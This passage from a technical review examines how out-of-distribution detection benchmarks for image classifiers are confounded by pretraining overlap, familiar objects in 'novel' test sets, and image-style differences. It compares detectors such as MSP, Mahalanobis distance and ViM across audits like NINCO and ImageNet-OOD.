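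The same paper has an experiment on bacterial DNA in which the novel classes were absent from pretraining. The classifier learned ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the 60 novel classes in the test were discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences from the familiar classes and from classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. Its AUROC with the Mahalanobis score was 77.5%, against 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network without pretraining. The type of network also changed, so pretraining may not account for all of the 12.7-point difference. Still, the result suggests that broad pretraining can help a detector even when it excludes the novel classes.

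### ImageNet-21K as both textbook and exam

The overlap is more direct in tests for ImageNet classifiers. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) lists five common test sets whose novel images come from ImageNet-21K, including both ImageNet splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K with labels may have trained on the same images that these tests use.

Researchers can avoid the overlap by choosing classes from elsewhere. The 1,316 species in a test set called Species were selected because they are absent from ImageNet-21K. More than half of the 64 classes in NINCO, built by Bitterwolf and colleagues, come from Species.

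Some of NINCO's classes are also in ImageNet-21K. In an appendix, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more with those classes than with the others, and found no substantial difference. If pretraining worked mainly by making the test classes familiar, it should have helped more with the classes it included.

This is the best evidence against the idea that exposure explains the gains, but it does not rule out some effect. With 64 classes that vary widely in difficulty, a difference of a few points would be hard to see. A class can also be missing from ImageNet-21K while its close relatives are present, so it may still be partly familiar to the network. A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same network twice, once with the test classes and once without them.

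### Models trained on the web

It is harder to tell whether vision-language models have already seen the novel classes. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, which probably include most of the everyday objects, animals and scenes in these tests. OpenAI did not release the pairs with the model, so outside researchers cannot directly check which test classes appear in them.

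Exposure on this scale does not guarantee good detection. When Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of CIFAR-100's classes and no further training, its AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 69.5%. Adding the names of CIFAR-10's classes raised it to 94.7%. CLIP had evidently learned enough to separate the two datasets, but the detector separated them well only when it was given the names of the novel classes.

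Wang and colleagues tested overlap indirectly by using YFCC-15M, part of CLIP's pretraining data, as the auxiliary set for Outlier Exposure. They treated each of more than 20 datasets in turn as the familiar one, and found no clear relation between a dataset's distance from YFCC-15M and detection performance. This is weak evidence that exposure during pretraining is harmless, because the experiment trained CLIP to treat images it had already learned from as outliers. Wang and colleagues suspect that this damaged its original features.

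### Novel to the model or novel to the task

The dispute stems from two meanings of "novel". Under the stricter one, an input is novel only if the model has never trained on its class. Zhang and colleagues apply a version of this standard to auxiliary images but exempt large pretrained models such as CLIP. The exemption is practical, since nobody could check all the pretraining data, but it means that a benchmark can exclude a class from the auxiliary images even though the network already learned it during pretraining.

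The alternative is to call an input novel if it falls outside the classifier's list of classes. This suits many deployed systems, because a company building a classifier today would normally start from a pretrained network and has no reason to remove what the network learned about trucks. Fort and colleagues defend even the use of known outliers as practical, since a team can collect a few examples in advance or add each newly detected outlier to the next round of training.

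If novelty requires an unseen class, the 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 does not measure novelty detection, though the DNA result and the gains from Outlier Exposure on emojis and noise remain valid. If novelty only requires a class to be missing from the detector's list of known classes, the 96% is a fair result for a system that will mostly encounter common objects. It is still little evidence of how well the system would detect a product that did not exist when pretraining ended, or a species that few people have photographed.

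Neither definition justifies the 99.9% on TinyImageNet. An operator cannot expect strange inputs to come from the same source as the auxiliary images, and the same detector did worse than MSP when they came from elsewhere. The Mahalanobis score also doesn't explain the rise from 85% to 96%, because it reached only 81.7% on the smaller ResNet.

Comparing detectors on one pretrained network is fairer, since they all start with the same exposure, but the resulting ranking may not hold for other kinds of network. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on larger datasets particularly helps detectors that use a network's features. In Fort and colleagues' results, the Mahalanobis score beat MSP by 0.6 points on the ResNet-50 and by 6.4 on the wide ResNet-101, although both networks had been trained on the same images.

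## ImageNet test sets that contain familiar objects

Many of the "novel" images in tests for ImageNet classifiers show objects from the training classes. These classifiers are usually trained on ImageNet-1k, whose 1,000 classes include mushrooms, plates and seashores, and few photo collections contain none of these classes. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked samples from the common test sets and found that, in three of the sets, more than half of the images contained familiar objects.

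### The test sets and the audit

Researchers assembled most of these sets by choosing classes that seemed to be missing from ImageNet-1k. The Places set has 9,822 photographs from 50 scene categories that its compilers described as absent from ImageNet-1k. Textures has 5,640 images of 47 patterns, such as "striped". Species and the iNaturalist plants come from iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of wildlife. ImageNet-O, one of the five sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, keeps only images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a familiar class.

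Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each set. They excluded ambiguous images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Test set | Source of the images | Share with familiar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
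| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| IN-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | ImageNet's 2010 edition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Photographs of patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | OpenImages | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

With 400 images, each share is uncertain by up to about five percentage points, so the order of the top three could change. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance. Species and the plants come from the same website, so the source alone does not determine how clean a set is. OpenImage-O, one of the two cleanest sets, consists of images that human labellers had judged novel.

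### Shared names and stray objects

Some of the overlap is in the class names, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination. Places includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet-1k class. The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly overlaps with the ImageNet-1k class "mushroom". The sets taken from ImageNet-21K count rainbow lorikeets and king vultures as novel, although "lorikeet" and "vulture" are training classes.

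Incidental contamination occurs when an image's label is new but the image also contains a familiar object. An image labeled "sky" may contain a plane, one labeled "table knife" may include a plate, and one labeled "striped" may show a zebra.

Removing classes by name does not remove familiar objects that happen to appear in images of other classes. Other researchers had already dropped four patterns (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled) from Textures because they matched ImageNet-1k classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found familiar objects in 20.0% of the remaining set, compared with 25.6% of the original. Checking names can also miss classes that overlap. WordNet does not place "police dog" above or below any other dog class, yet the photographs under that label mostly show German shepherds, which are a training class.

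Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that people have to check every image to make a test set both clean and challenging. An automatic filter could replace them only if it could already solve the problem the test is meant to pose.

The audit uses a strict rule that counts an image as familiar if any object from a training class is visible, even in the background or partly hidden. This is debatable for a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges behind it. Under the rule, the detector should accept the image because oranges are a training class. But ImageNet-1k has no flying foxes, so a user who wants to identify the main subject would probably want the detector to flag it. A rule based on the main subject would lower the shares in the table, but the audit doesn't show by how much because it combines both kinds of contamination in one figure per set.

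### Why contamination lowers scores

Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, because correctly accepting a familiar object counts as a miss. It can also lower a good classifier's score more than a poor one's.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran two classifiers on the flying fox image. The 95% threshold was an MSP of 38% for both networks. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with confidence above the threshold, which the test counted as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with confidence below it, which the test counted as a success.

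They then measured FPR95 before and after removing the contaminated images, using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ID is the positive class here, so cleaning the novel set does not move the threshold. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. The percentages imply the following counts for the sample of 400:

| Images accepted as familiar | MSP | Mahalanobis |
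|---|---|---|
| Of 172 novel images | 70 (40.7%) | 28 (16.3%) |
| Of 228 images with familiar objects | 195 (85.5%) | 170 (74.6%) |
| Of all 400 | 265 (66.2%) | 198 (49.5%) |

The Mahalanobis distance leads MSP by 16.7 points on the full sample and by 24.4 on the clean one, so contamination hid part of a real improvement. On Places, its lead grows from 1.2 points to 7.9. A researcher with only the full Places sample could reasonably have concluded that the two detectors were equally good.

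On Species, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 67 fewer images than MSP, but 25 of those 67 contained familiar objects. More than a third of its advantage on the full sample therefore came from rejecting images that it should have accepted.

### The score of a perfect detector

Let $c$ be the share of test images with familiar objects, $a$ the share of those that the detector accepts, and $m$ the share of truly novel images that it accepts. The published score is then

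$$\text{FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,m$$

A perfect detector accepts no novel images, so $m = 0$. It accepts images with familiar objects at least as often as it accepts ordinary ImageNet images, so $a$ is between 95% and 100%. On Places, where $c$ is 59.5%, a perfect detector's FPR95 would be between 56.5% and 59.5%. The same calculation gives 54% to 57% for Species and 51% to 53% for the easy split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

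Real detectors now score far below these values. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large classifier, and the best had an FPR95 of 25.3% on Places. Even if it accepted no novel images, it accepted at most 25.3 / 59.5, or 42.5%, of the images with familiar objects and rejected the other 57.5% or more.

The true figure is probably higher, because the detector also misses some novel images. On the 153 Places images left after the cleaning, the best of the same 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 9.2%. If the detector with an FPR95 of 25.3% accepts at least 9.2% of novel images, the formula implies that it rejects about 64% of the images with familiar objects.

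An FPR95 of 25.3% therefore overstates how often a good detector misses novel images, since the best rate on clean images is 9.2%. It also looks better than a perfect score because the detector wrongly rejects so many familiar objects. Once FPR95 on Places is below about 57%, lowering it further requires wrongly rejecting more familiar objects, regardless of other improvements.

ResNet-50 came closest to the perfect score on Places, at 64.9%, but it was the weakest of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. On all 2,715 clean images that remained from the eleven sets, its best FPR95 was 51.6%, against 12.2% for EVA02-L. The ranking of these two networks on Places is therefore correct, even though the scores themselves mean little.

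Several assumptions affect the 57.5%:

- **Sampling error.** The contamination share for Places has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 64%. At the low end, the detector would still have rejected about 54% of the images with familiar objects.
- **Unclear images.** If every image that the auditors left out was novel, the contamination share would be about 55.5%, and the detector would again have rejected about 54%.
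- **A possible mismatch between the sets.** Rozumnyi and colleagues list 10,000 Places images, while the audit describes 9,822. If the sets are otherwise the same and the extra images are all novel, the contamination share falls only to 58.4%.

If all three went the wrong way, the rejected share would be about half. The strict rule matters more, because if only the main subject counted, the contamination share might fall below 50%, and some of the rejections would be correct.

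It is unclear why detectors reject so many familiar objects. Some of the objects are small or partly hidden, so the classifier may not recognise them. The detectors may also respond to the look of the scene photographs, as ODIN probably did when it rejected TinyImageNet's dogs. If the first explanation is right, better classifiers should eventually score worse on the contaminated set, which would make it useless for measuring their progress.

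### NINCO and the closest classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace these sets. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, including wildlife, food, household objects and a few scenes. They chose the classes and inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. They removed an image if any familiar object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the novel object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

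They also did not allow Sumatran orangutans as a novel class. The ImageNet-1k class "orangutan" lists the scientific name of the Bornean species, but its other names also fit the Sumatran one.

The reviewers saw a vision transformer's five most likely classes beside each image, to help them remember the 1,000 classes. This may slightly favour similar networks, since the reviewers were more likely to notice familiar objects that the transformer had recognised. Any familiar objects they missed would tend to be ones the transformer had missed too, and would lower its score less than other networks' scores.

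Averages on NINCO give each class equal weight. The best result came from the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with a mean FPR95 of 27.5%, against 51.9% for MSP on the same network. The classes differ enormously:

| Novel class | Similar ImageNet-1k class | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 100% | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 90% | 91% |
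| Donuts | Bagel | 81% | 84% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 67% | 69% |
| Windsor chair | – | 97% | 15% |
| French fries | – | 38% | 3% |
| Sweet pea | – | 10% | 0% |

The Mahalanobis distance nearly halves the average but makes almost no difference for the four classes with a close relative in ImageNet-1k. Most classes have about 100 images, so the small differences in those four rows could be due to chance. Switching detectors would greatly help an operator who expects unfamiliar chairs but not one who expects unfamiliar seals.

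The fur seals are difficult to recognise, but the images contain enough information to do so. A transformer trained on the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal", labelled 92% of these images correctly and only 6% as sea lions. A detector trained on sea lions but not fur seals does not use this information.

The lead over MSP also depends on the network. On a ResNet-50 without extra pretraining, MSP had a mean FPR95 of 72.4%. Four later methods did worse: the max logit (74.3%), the energy score (77.9%), the Mahalanobis distance (85.9%) and ReAct (97.4%), which caps a network's largest activations. The best detector on this network, at 62.1%, compared the direction of an image's features with the average direction for each class.

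NINCO removes the errors caused by familiar objects, but a detector's average score on it does not estimate how often the detector would fail in use. Bitterwolf and colleagues picked varied and challenging classes because nobody can draw a random sample from everything a camera might see. They recommend publishing the results for each class so that readers can look up results for the kinds of input they expect.

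### Black frames and coloured stripes

Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues released 17 sets of synthetic images that any sensible detector should reject. Some are plain black, white or grey, while others show coloured stripes, random noise or the shuffled pixels of a photograph. Each set has 400 images, and a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

Some of the strongest detectors on photographs failed these tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1k. The Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines features with logits, both accepted every black, white, grey and single-coloured image. MSP rejected all of these but accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes.

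The Mahalanobis distance, a variant of it and ViM each failed more than one of the 17 synthetic sets on at least 21 of the 26 networks. But the combination of network and method that did best on NINCO passed all 17.

The number of failed sets slightly exaggerates the problem because several sets overlap. Plain black images are also almost identical after resizing, so accepting all 400 is closer to one mistake than to 400. An operator could catch blank frames with a simple check for variation between pixels. But a broken or covered camera can produce such frames, and a test made only of photographs would not show that a detector accepts them as familiar.

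### When the detector learns from the "novel" class

A different kind of leak can push AUROC below 50%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examined a test in which a network sorts scanned documents by type and a detector flags new types. The test counted memos as novel, although the network had trained on memos and the detector had learned from them what familiar documents look like.

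The detector switches off parts of the network and measures how the network's features respond. Its AUROC, averaged over five runs, was 32.6%, so it usually rated memos as more familiar than the documents that counted as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained both the network and the detector, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. The same correction raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 55.5% to 93.7%.

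The fault here lies in the data that the detector learns from, rather than in the test images as with the ImageNet sets. To isolate the cause, Balachandran kept each image classifier fixed and removed the supposedly novel class only from the detector's data. Across 20 such comparisons, the better of two standard detectors had an AUROC between 25% and 78% when the class was included, and between 81% and 100% when it was removed. The networks had trained on those classes in both cases. A network's earlier exposure to a class therefore need not prevent detection, but including the class in the data that defines normal for the detector usually does.

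Balachandran proposes a check that doesn't require retraining the network. An auditor trains a simple classifier on labelled examples of both the familiar and the "novel" inputs, and compares it with detectors trained only on familiar data. The auditor infers a leak if the classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the best detector's is below 65%. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

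Balachandran also applied the check to 24 standard pairings of familiar and novel datasets, using classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that flag to the difficulty of the task. Taking novel images from a separate dataset does not seem to cause this leak, because the detector never learns from those images.

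The audit included no ImageNet tests, and its document test came from Balachandran's own earlier work, so the audit gives little idea of how common the leak is elsewhere. Passing the check also doesn't mean that the images used as novel really are. Nine of the ten classes in STL-10, a set of photographs, are also in CIFAR-10, yet both CIFAR-10 classifiers passed when Balachandran used STL-10 as the novel set.

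## ImageNet-OOD: separating new classes from new image styles

NINCO and OpenImage-O contain few or no familiar objects, but their photographs come mostly from outside ImageNet, so a detector may flag them for their style rather than their new classes. To avoid this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* from novel images in ImageNet's own collection. Three newer detectors beat MSP by 3.3 to 5.5 points of AUROC on OpenImage-O, but on ImageNet-OOD they ranged from 0.3 points below MSP to 0.7 points above it.

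### Choosing the classes

The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k are a subset of ImageNet-21K, and the photographs for both were gathered in the same way, so new classes from ImageNet-21K should have photographs in a similar style. Earlier tests also used ImageNet-21K, but many of their images contained objects from the 1,000 original classes, so Yang and colleagues put most of their effort into choosing the new classes.

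ImageNet-OOD excludes every ImageNet-1k class, along with its ancestors and descendants in WordNet. It leaves out "frozen dessert", for example, because that class includes ice cream, which is in ImageNet-1k. It also excludes everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones there. Photographs of herbivores show cattle, but WordNet places neither class above the other, so removing ancestors and descendants would miss the overlap.

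What counts as new can also be unclear, as with the poodle in Vaze and colleagues' example. A network trained only to separate dogs from vehicles may have learned to recognize animals in general, including cats. Yang and colleagues therefore expanded each familiar class to the broadest category that it didn't share with another familiar class, and excluded new classes that fell within that category.

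Finding look-alike classes required human judgement. Checking 5,074 candidate classes against all 1,000 familiar ones would have taken more than five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues compared each familiar class only with its sisters, the classes that share its direct parent in WordNet. The sisters of "microwave", for example, include "food processor" and "coffee maker". This left 13,831 pairs to check using sample photographs. The researchers rejected classes such as "viola", which people confuse with "violin", and "aqualung", whose photographs nearly all show scuba divers, a familiar class.

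The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Selecting the classes took 20 hours, and a final review of the images took six. That is less than a second per image, so the review cannot have been as strict as NINCO's, and some familiar objects probably remain in the backgrounds. The published class list also departs slightly from the stated rule. It has no animals, but it includes food plants such as onions and mangoes, and people such as astronauts and nurses.

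### How much of the lead survives

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. Besides the scores already described, the detectors included ASH-B, which sets most of a network's activations to zero and makes the rest equal, and Max-Cosine, which compares the direction of an image's features with that of each class's weights. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest training images in feature space. The table gives average AUROC and the lead over MSP in points.

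| Detector | OpenImage-O | Lead | ImageNet-OOD | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | – | 79.8% | – |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | +5.5 | 79.5% | −0.3 |
| ViM | 88.9% | +4.3 | 79.8% | 0.0 |
| Max logit | 87.9% | +3.3 | 80.5% | +0.7 |
| Energy | 87.6% | +3.0 | 79.9% | +0.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | +1.2 | 80.7% | +0.9 |
| ReAct | 82.7% | −1.9 | 63.4% | −16.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | −8.6 | 64.8% | −15.0 |
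| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | −8.6 | 59.3% | −20.5 |

The paper reports a 0.7-point improvement for the best detector on ImageNet-OOD, but Max-Cosine improves by 0.9 points. Max-Cosine keeps most of its small lead, while ASH-B and ViM lose all of theirs. ODIN, which Yang and colleagues tested only on a ResNet-50, leads MSP by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O and 1.2 on ImageNet-OOD.

If style explains the whole difference, OpenImage-O inflated the leads of max logit, ViM and ASH-B by 2.6, 4.3 and 5.8 points. But the two tests also differ in their novel classes. Those in ImageNet-OOD are closely related to familiar classes, which would make them harder to detect even if the image styles matched, and newer detectors may be less useful for such classes.

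*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, on a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, ASH-B beat MSP by 6.4 points on Textures and 2.6 on OpenImage-O but trailed it by about one point on both SSB-hard and NINCO. NINCO's photographs come mostly from outside ImageNet, so a different image style alone was evidently not enough to give ASH-B a lead. The closeness of the classes probably accounts for part of what the newer detectors lost on ImageNet-OOD.

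Some direct evidence also suggests that detectors respond to image style. Yang and colleagues found that the images ViM rated as most novel compared with MSP tended to resemble textures, and that ASH-B tended to flag images containing text. Such images seemed more common in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD, although this is based on a dozen examples per dataset and detector.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar styles

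A more controlled experiment compared new classes with familiar classes in new styles. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1k classes. Yang and colleagues measured how far each image in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD lay from the nearest ImageNet-1k image. They computed these distances with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs.

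They then divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance, calculated each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet-1k images, and fitted a straight line for each dataset:

$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. At similar distances, the detector therefore responded more strongly to a familiar object in a new style than to a new class. ViM and ReAct showed the same pattern, but MSP's two intervals overlapped.

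The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. $\alpha$ is each line's height at zero distance, so the gap between the two values holds at other distances only if the slopes are similar. The distances also depend on the network used to measure them.

Classifiers often mislabel cartoons and paintings, so a low score for such an image may be a sensible warning. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted only correctly classified images. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and recorded how many correct predictions it would discard:

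| Detector | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| Max logit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 80.2% | 91.7% |

Max logit and MSP are practically tied on ordinary photographs, but on ImageNet-R max logit discards 17 more correct predictions in every hundred than MSP does. A test whose familiar images are all ordinary photographs does not measure this difference.

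Even a modest change to an image can greatly lower some detectors' scores. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a ResNet-50 still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct each scored the photograph above more than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, MSP scored it above 95.3% of them, energy above 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. This is a single image chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often zooming has this effect.

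The last of these experiments used networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so Yang and colleagues argue that nothing should count as familiar to it and that a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 50%. They tested seven detectors on five such ResNet-50s. The detectors tended to rate heavily blurred photographs as more novel than clean ones, with AUROCs above 50%, and noisy photographs as less novel.

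This result is less damaging than it sounds, because random networks still pass on information about an image's sharpness and contrast. A detector that compares their outputs for a new image with their outputs for the training images can reasonably detect blur. The random networks also tended to score ImageNet-R as familiar, the opposite of what trained networks do, so the experiment does not explain how trained detectors respond to cartoons.

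The random-network test is more useful as a check on the new dataset. The random networks scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, much as the smoothness formula did on the repaired CIFAR-10 test sets, so the images probably do not differ from ImageNet-1k's in any crude way. Rozumnyi and colleagues object that the images still come from outside the process that produced ImageNet-1k and may differ in ways a detector could exploit. The test cannot rule out subtler differences, such as how photographers frame the objects.

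### Catching mistakes instead of new classes

Many papers on OOD detection say that its purpose is to stop classifiers from failing unnoticed. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* both argue that researchers with this purpose should test how well detectors catch the classifier's errors. In this task, called failure detection, the detector should accept a cartoon dog that the classifier recognises, but flag an ordinary dog that the classifier labels a cat and every image of a new class.

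On this task, MSP beat all eight other detectors in every comparison that Yang and colleagues ran. With ImageNet-OOD as the novel set, its AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 84.8% for Max-Cosine, 84.1% for max logit and 82.5% for ViM. With OpenImage-O, ASH-B went from 5.5 points ahead to 1.7 points behind.

The reversal is odd at first sight, since both tasks require the detector to flag the same novel images. It comes from the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the ordinary AUROC for new classes is a weighted average:

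$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the chance that a correctly classified familiar image scores higher than a novel one, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same chance for a misclassified familiar image. Yang and colleagues measured both, as well as how well each detector separates right predictions from wrong ones:

| Comparison | MSP | Max logit | Energy |
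|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified against novel | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified against novel | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly classified against misclassified | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

For a classifier with 76% accuracy, typical of a standard ResNet-50, these figures give an AUROC of 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for max logit. Compared with MSP, max logit loses 0.5 points of AUROC on correctly classified images and gains 1.7 on misclassified ones. Its whole gain therefore comes from giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

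For example, suppose a classifier shown a photograph of a dog assigns a logit of 10 to each of two similar breeds and much lower logits to every other class. The MSP is only about 50%, but the max logit is 10, the same as if only one breed had scored that high. That high score is correct for detecting new classes, since the dog is familiar, but wrong for catching mistakes, since the classifier could just as easily pick the wrong breed as the right one.

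Yang and colleagues rightly call this the opposite of the ideal behaviour for catching failures. But for someone who wants to collect photographs of new classes, flagging an ambiguous photograph of a dog is a false alarm, and max logit has a small but real advantage.

The usual procedure rewards detectors for accepting familiar images that the classifier mislabels, so Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving those images out of tests on new classes. Under that rule, only the top row of the table counts, and max logit scores 0.6 points lower than MSP.

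Their own study covered wildlife photographs, tissue slides and several standard datasets. They measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, which credits a detector for improving the classifier as well as for ranking its mistakes. No method they took from the literature beat MSP across the whole range of failures. With a vision transformer on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the average error rate was 1.42% for MSP, 2.14% for the Mahalanobis distance and 2.35% for max logit. New classes were the exception. When the test included CIFAR-10 images as novel inputs, the Mahalanobis distance did best of the three, at 21.9% against 23.8% for MSP.

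Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding error that makes MSP look worse than it is. Computers usually store the probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round very confident predictions to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered MSP's AUROC for detecting wrong predictions from 94.9% to 85.9%. An equally good score that avoided the error could have looked nine points better. The effect was marginal on convolutional networks, so it probably does not affect the ImageNet-OOD comparison.

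### What the test leaves out

Leaving out animals avoids disputes over labels, but it also removes some of the hardest cases. In NINCO, the Galápagos fur seal and the cat-faced spider were among the classes that detectors missed most often. The test is also unbalanced, because many of ImageNet-1k's classes are animals and none of the new ones are. A detector that gave animals higher scores would do better on ImageNet-OOD without being any better at recognising new objects.

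The choice of networks is a more serious limitation. All 13 are convolutional designs, such as ResNets and DenseNets, trained only on ImageNet-1k. Most of the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested are newer and had much broader pretraining. The best AUROC for each network on ImageNet-OOD ranged from 85.6% with a ResNet-50 to 96.2% with EVA02-L. The best detector for EVA02-L was NECO, another feature-based method. These figures show how much the network matters, but each is the best of 21 results, so they do not show how far the best detector was ahead of MSP.

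### Newer detectors on the same network

The Mahalanobis distance did badly in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but Müller and Hein (2025) have since improved it. In *Mahalanobis++*, they found that the length of the feature vectors varies much more than the method assumes. On a network where the method worked poorly, the detector rated images with short feature vectors as familiar regardless of their content. They therefore rescale each vector to length one, replacing $h(x)$ with $h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, before computing the class centres, the covariance and the distance.

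Every detector was tested on the same 44 networks. Averaged over the networks and five test sets, FPR95 was 52.7% for MSP, 42.5% for the original Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for Mahalanobis++. Rescaling also fixed many of the failures on blank and striped images. With one SwinV2 network, the original method failed on 10 of the 17 synthetic sets, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

The five test sets did not include ImageNet-OOD. The nearest substitute is SSB-hard, whose images also come from ImageNet-21K. The table shows FPR95 for three networks, with MSP before the arrow and Mahalanobis++ after it.

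| Network | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 41.4% → 22.4% | 60.1% → 46.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 48.2% → 31.3% | 63.8% → 62.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 61.0% → 38.8% | 73.2% → 62.8% |

Mahalanobis++ improves on MSP in all six comparisons, but by less on SSB-hard. This is weak evidence that detectors gain less when the novel images come from ImageNet itself, because SSB-hard contains many familiar objects, which can hide real gains, and all three networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

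The gains do not depend on that pretraining. On seven ConvNeXt and DeiT3 networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 on NINCO by 10 to 21 points. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found a similar advantage on NINCO with another set of networks, averaging 55.8% for MSP and 45.0% for Mahalanobis++. These results are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' view that simple scores such as MSP still tend to match the best methods, even on more sophisticated benchmarks.

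Neither Müller and Hein's results nor the best-of-21 scores show whether Mahalanobis++ beats MSP on ImageNet-OOD, so the question remains open. Some gain is likely, given its large lead on NINCO, which has no familiar objects and many closely related classes. The closest evidence comes from a different score on a different kind of model. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes ImageNet-OOD among its test sets for CLIP and proposes LogitGap, the average difference between the highest logit and the others. It reports that LogitGap outperforms existing scores on CLIP, including one computed the same way as MSP.

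The style problem is worse for detectors fitted on examples of novel images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear detector to the features of 11 ImageNet networks. Its average AUROC was 98.9% on new images from a dataset used in the fitting, but 91.7% on a dataset left out. A reference score that used no novel images reached 89.1%, so only 2.5 of the apparent 9.8 points of improvement carried over to the left-out dataset. On CIFAR-100 networks, the fitted detector scored 94.5% on datasets used in the fitting and 74.7% on the one left out, which was 6.1 points below the reference.

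Lee and Kang found no such inflation when they tuned a single constant on a benchmark's designated validation set, the usual way to adjust these detectors. Mahalanobis++ uses no novel images, so this kind of inflation cannot explain its lead.

### When a change of style is worth flagging

A detector that responds to style may be working correctly. If a lens gets dirty, the camera's owner will want to know, even if the classifier still labels most of the blurred images correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a detector intended to catch both new classes and changes of style, and tests it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C as well as on NINCO.

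Researchers still disagree about how to label such images. *MM++* (2026) counts ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C as near-OOD, so a detector scores better for rejecting a cartoon of a dog from a class it was trained on, but the same rejection lowers its score in Yang and colleagues' test for new classes. Two papers can therefore correctly report opposite results on the same images.

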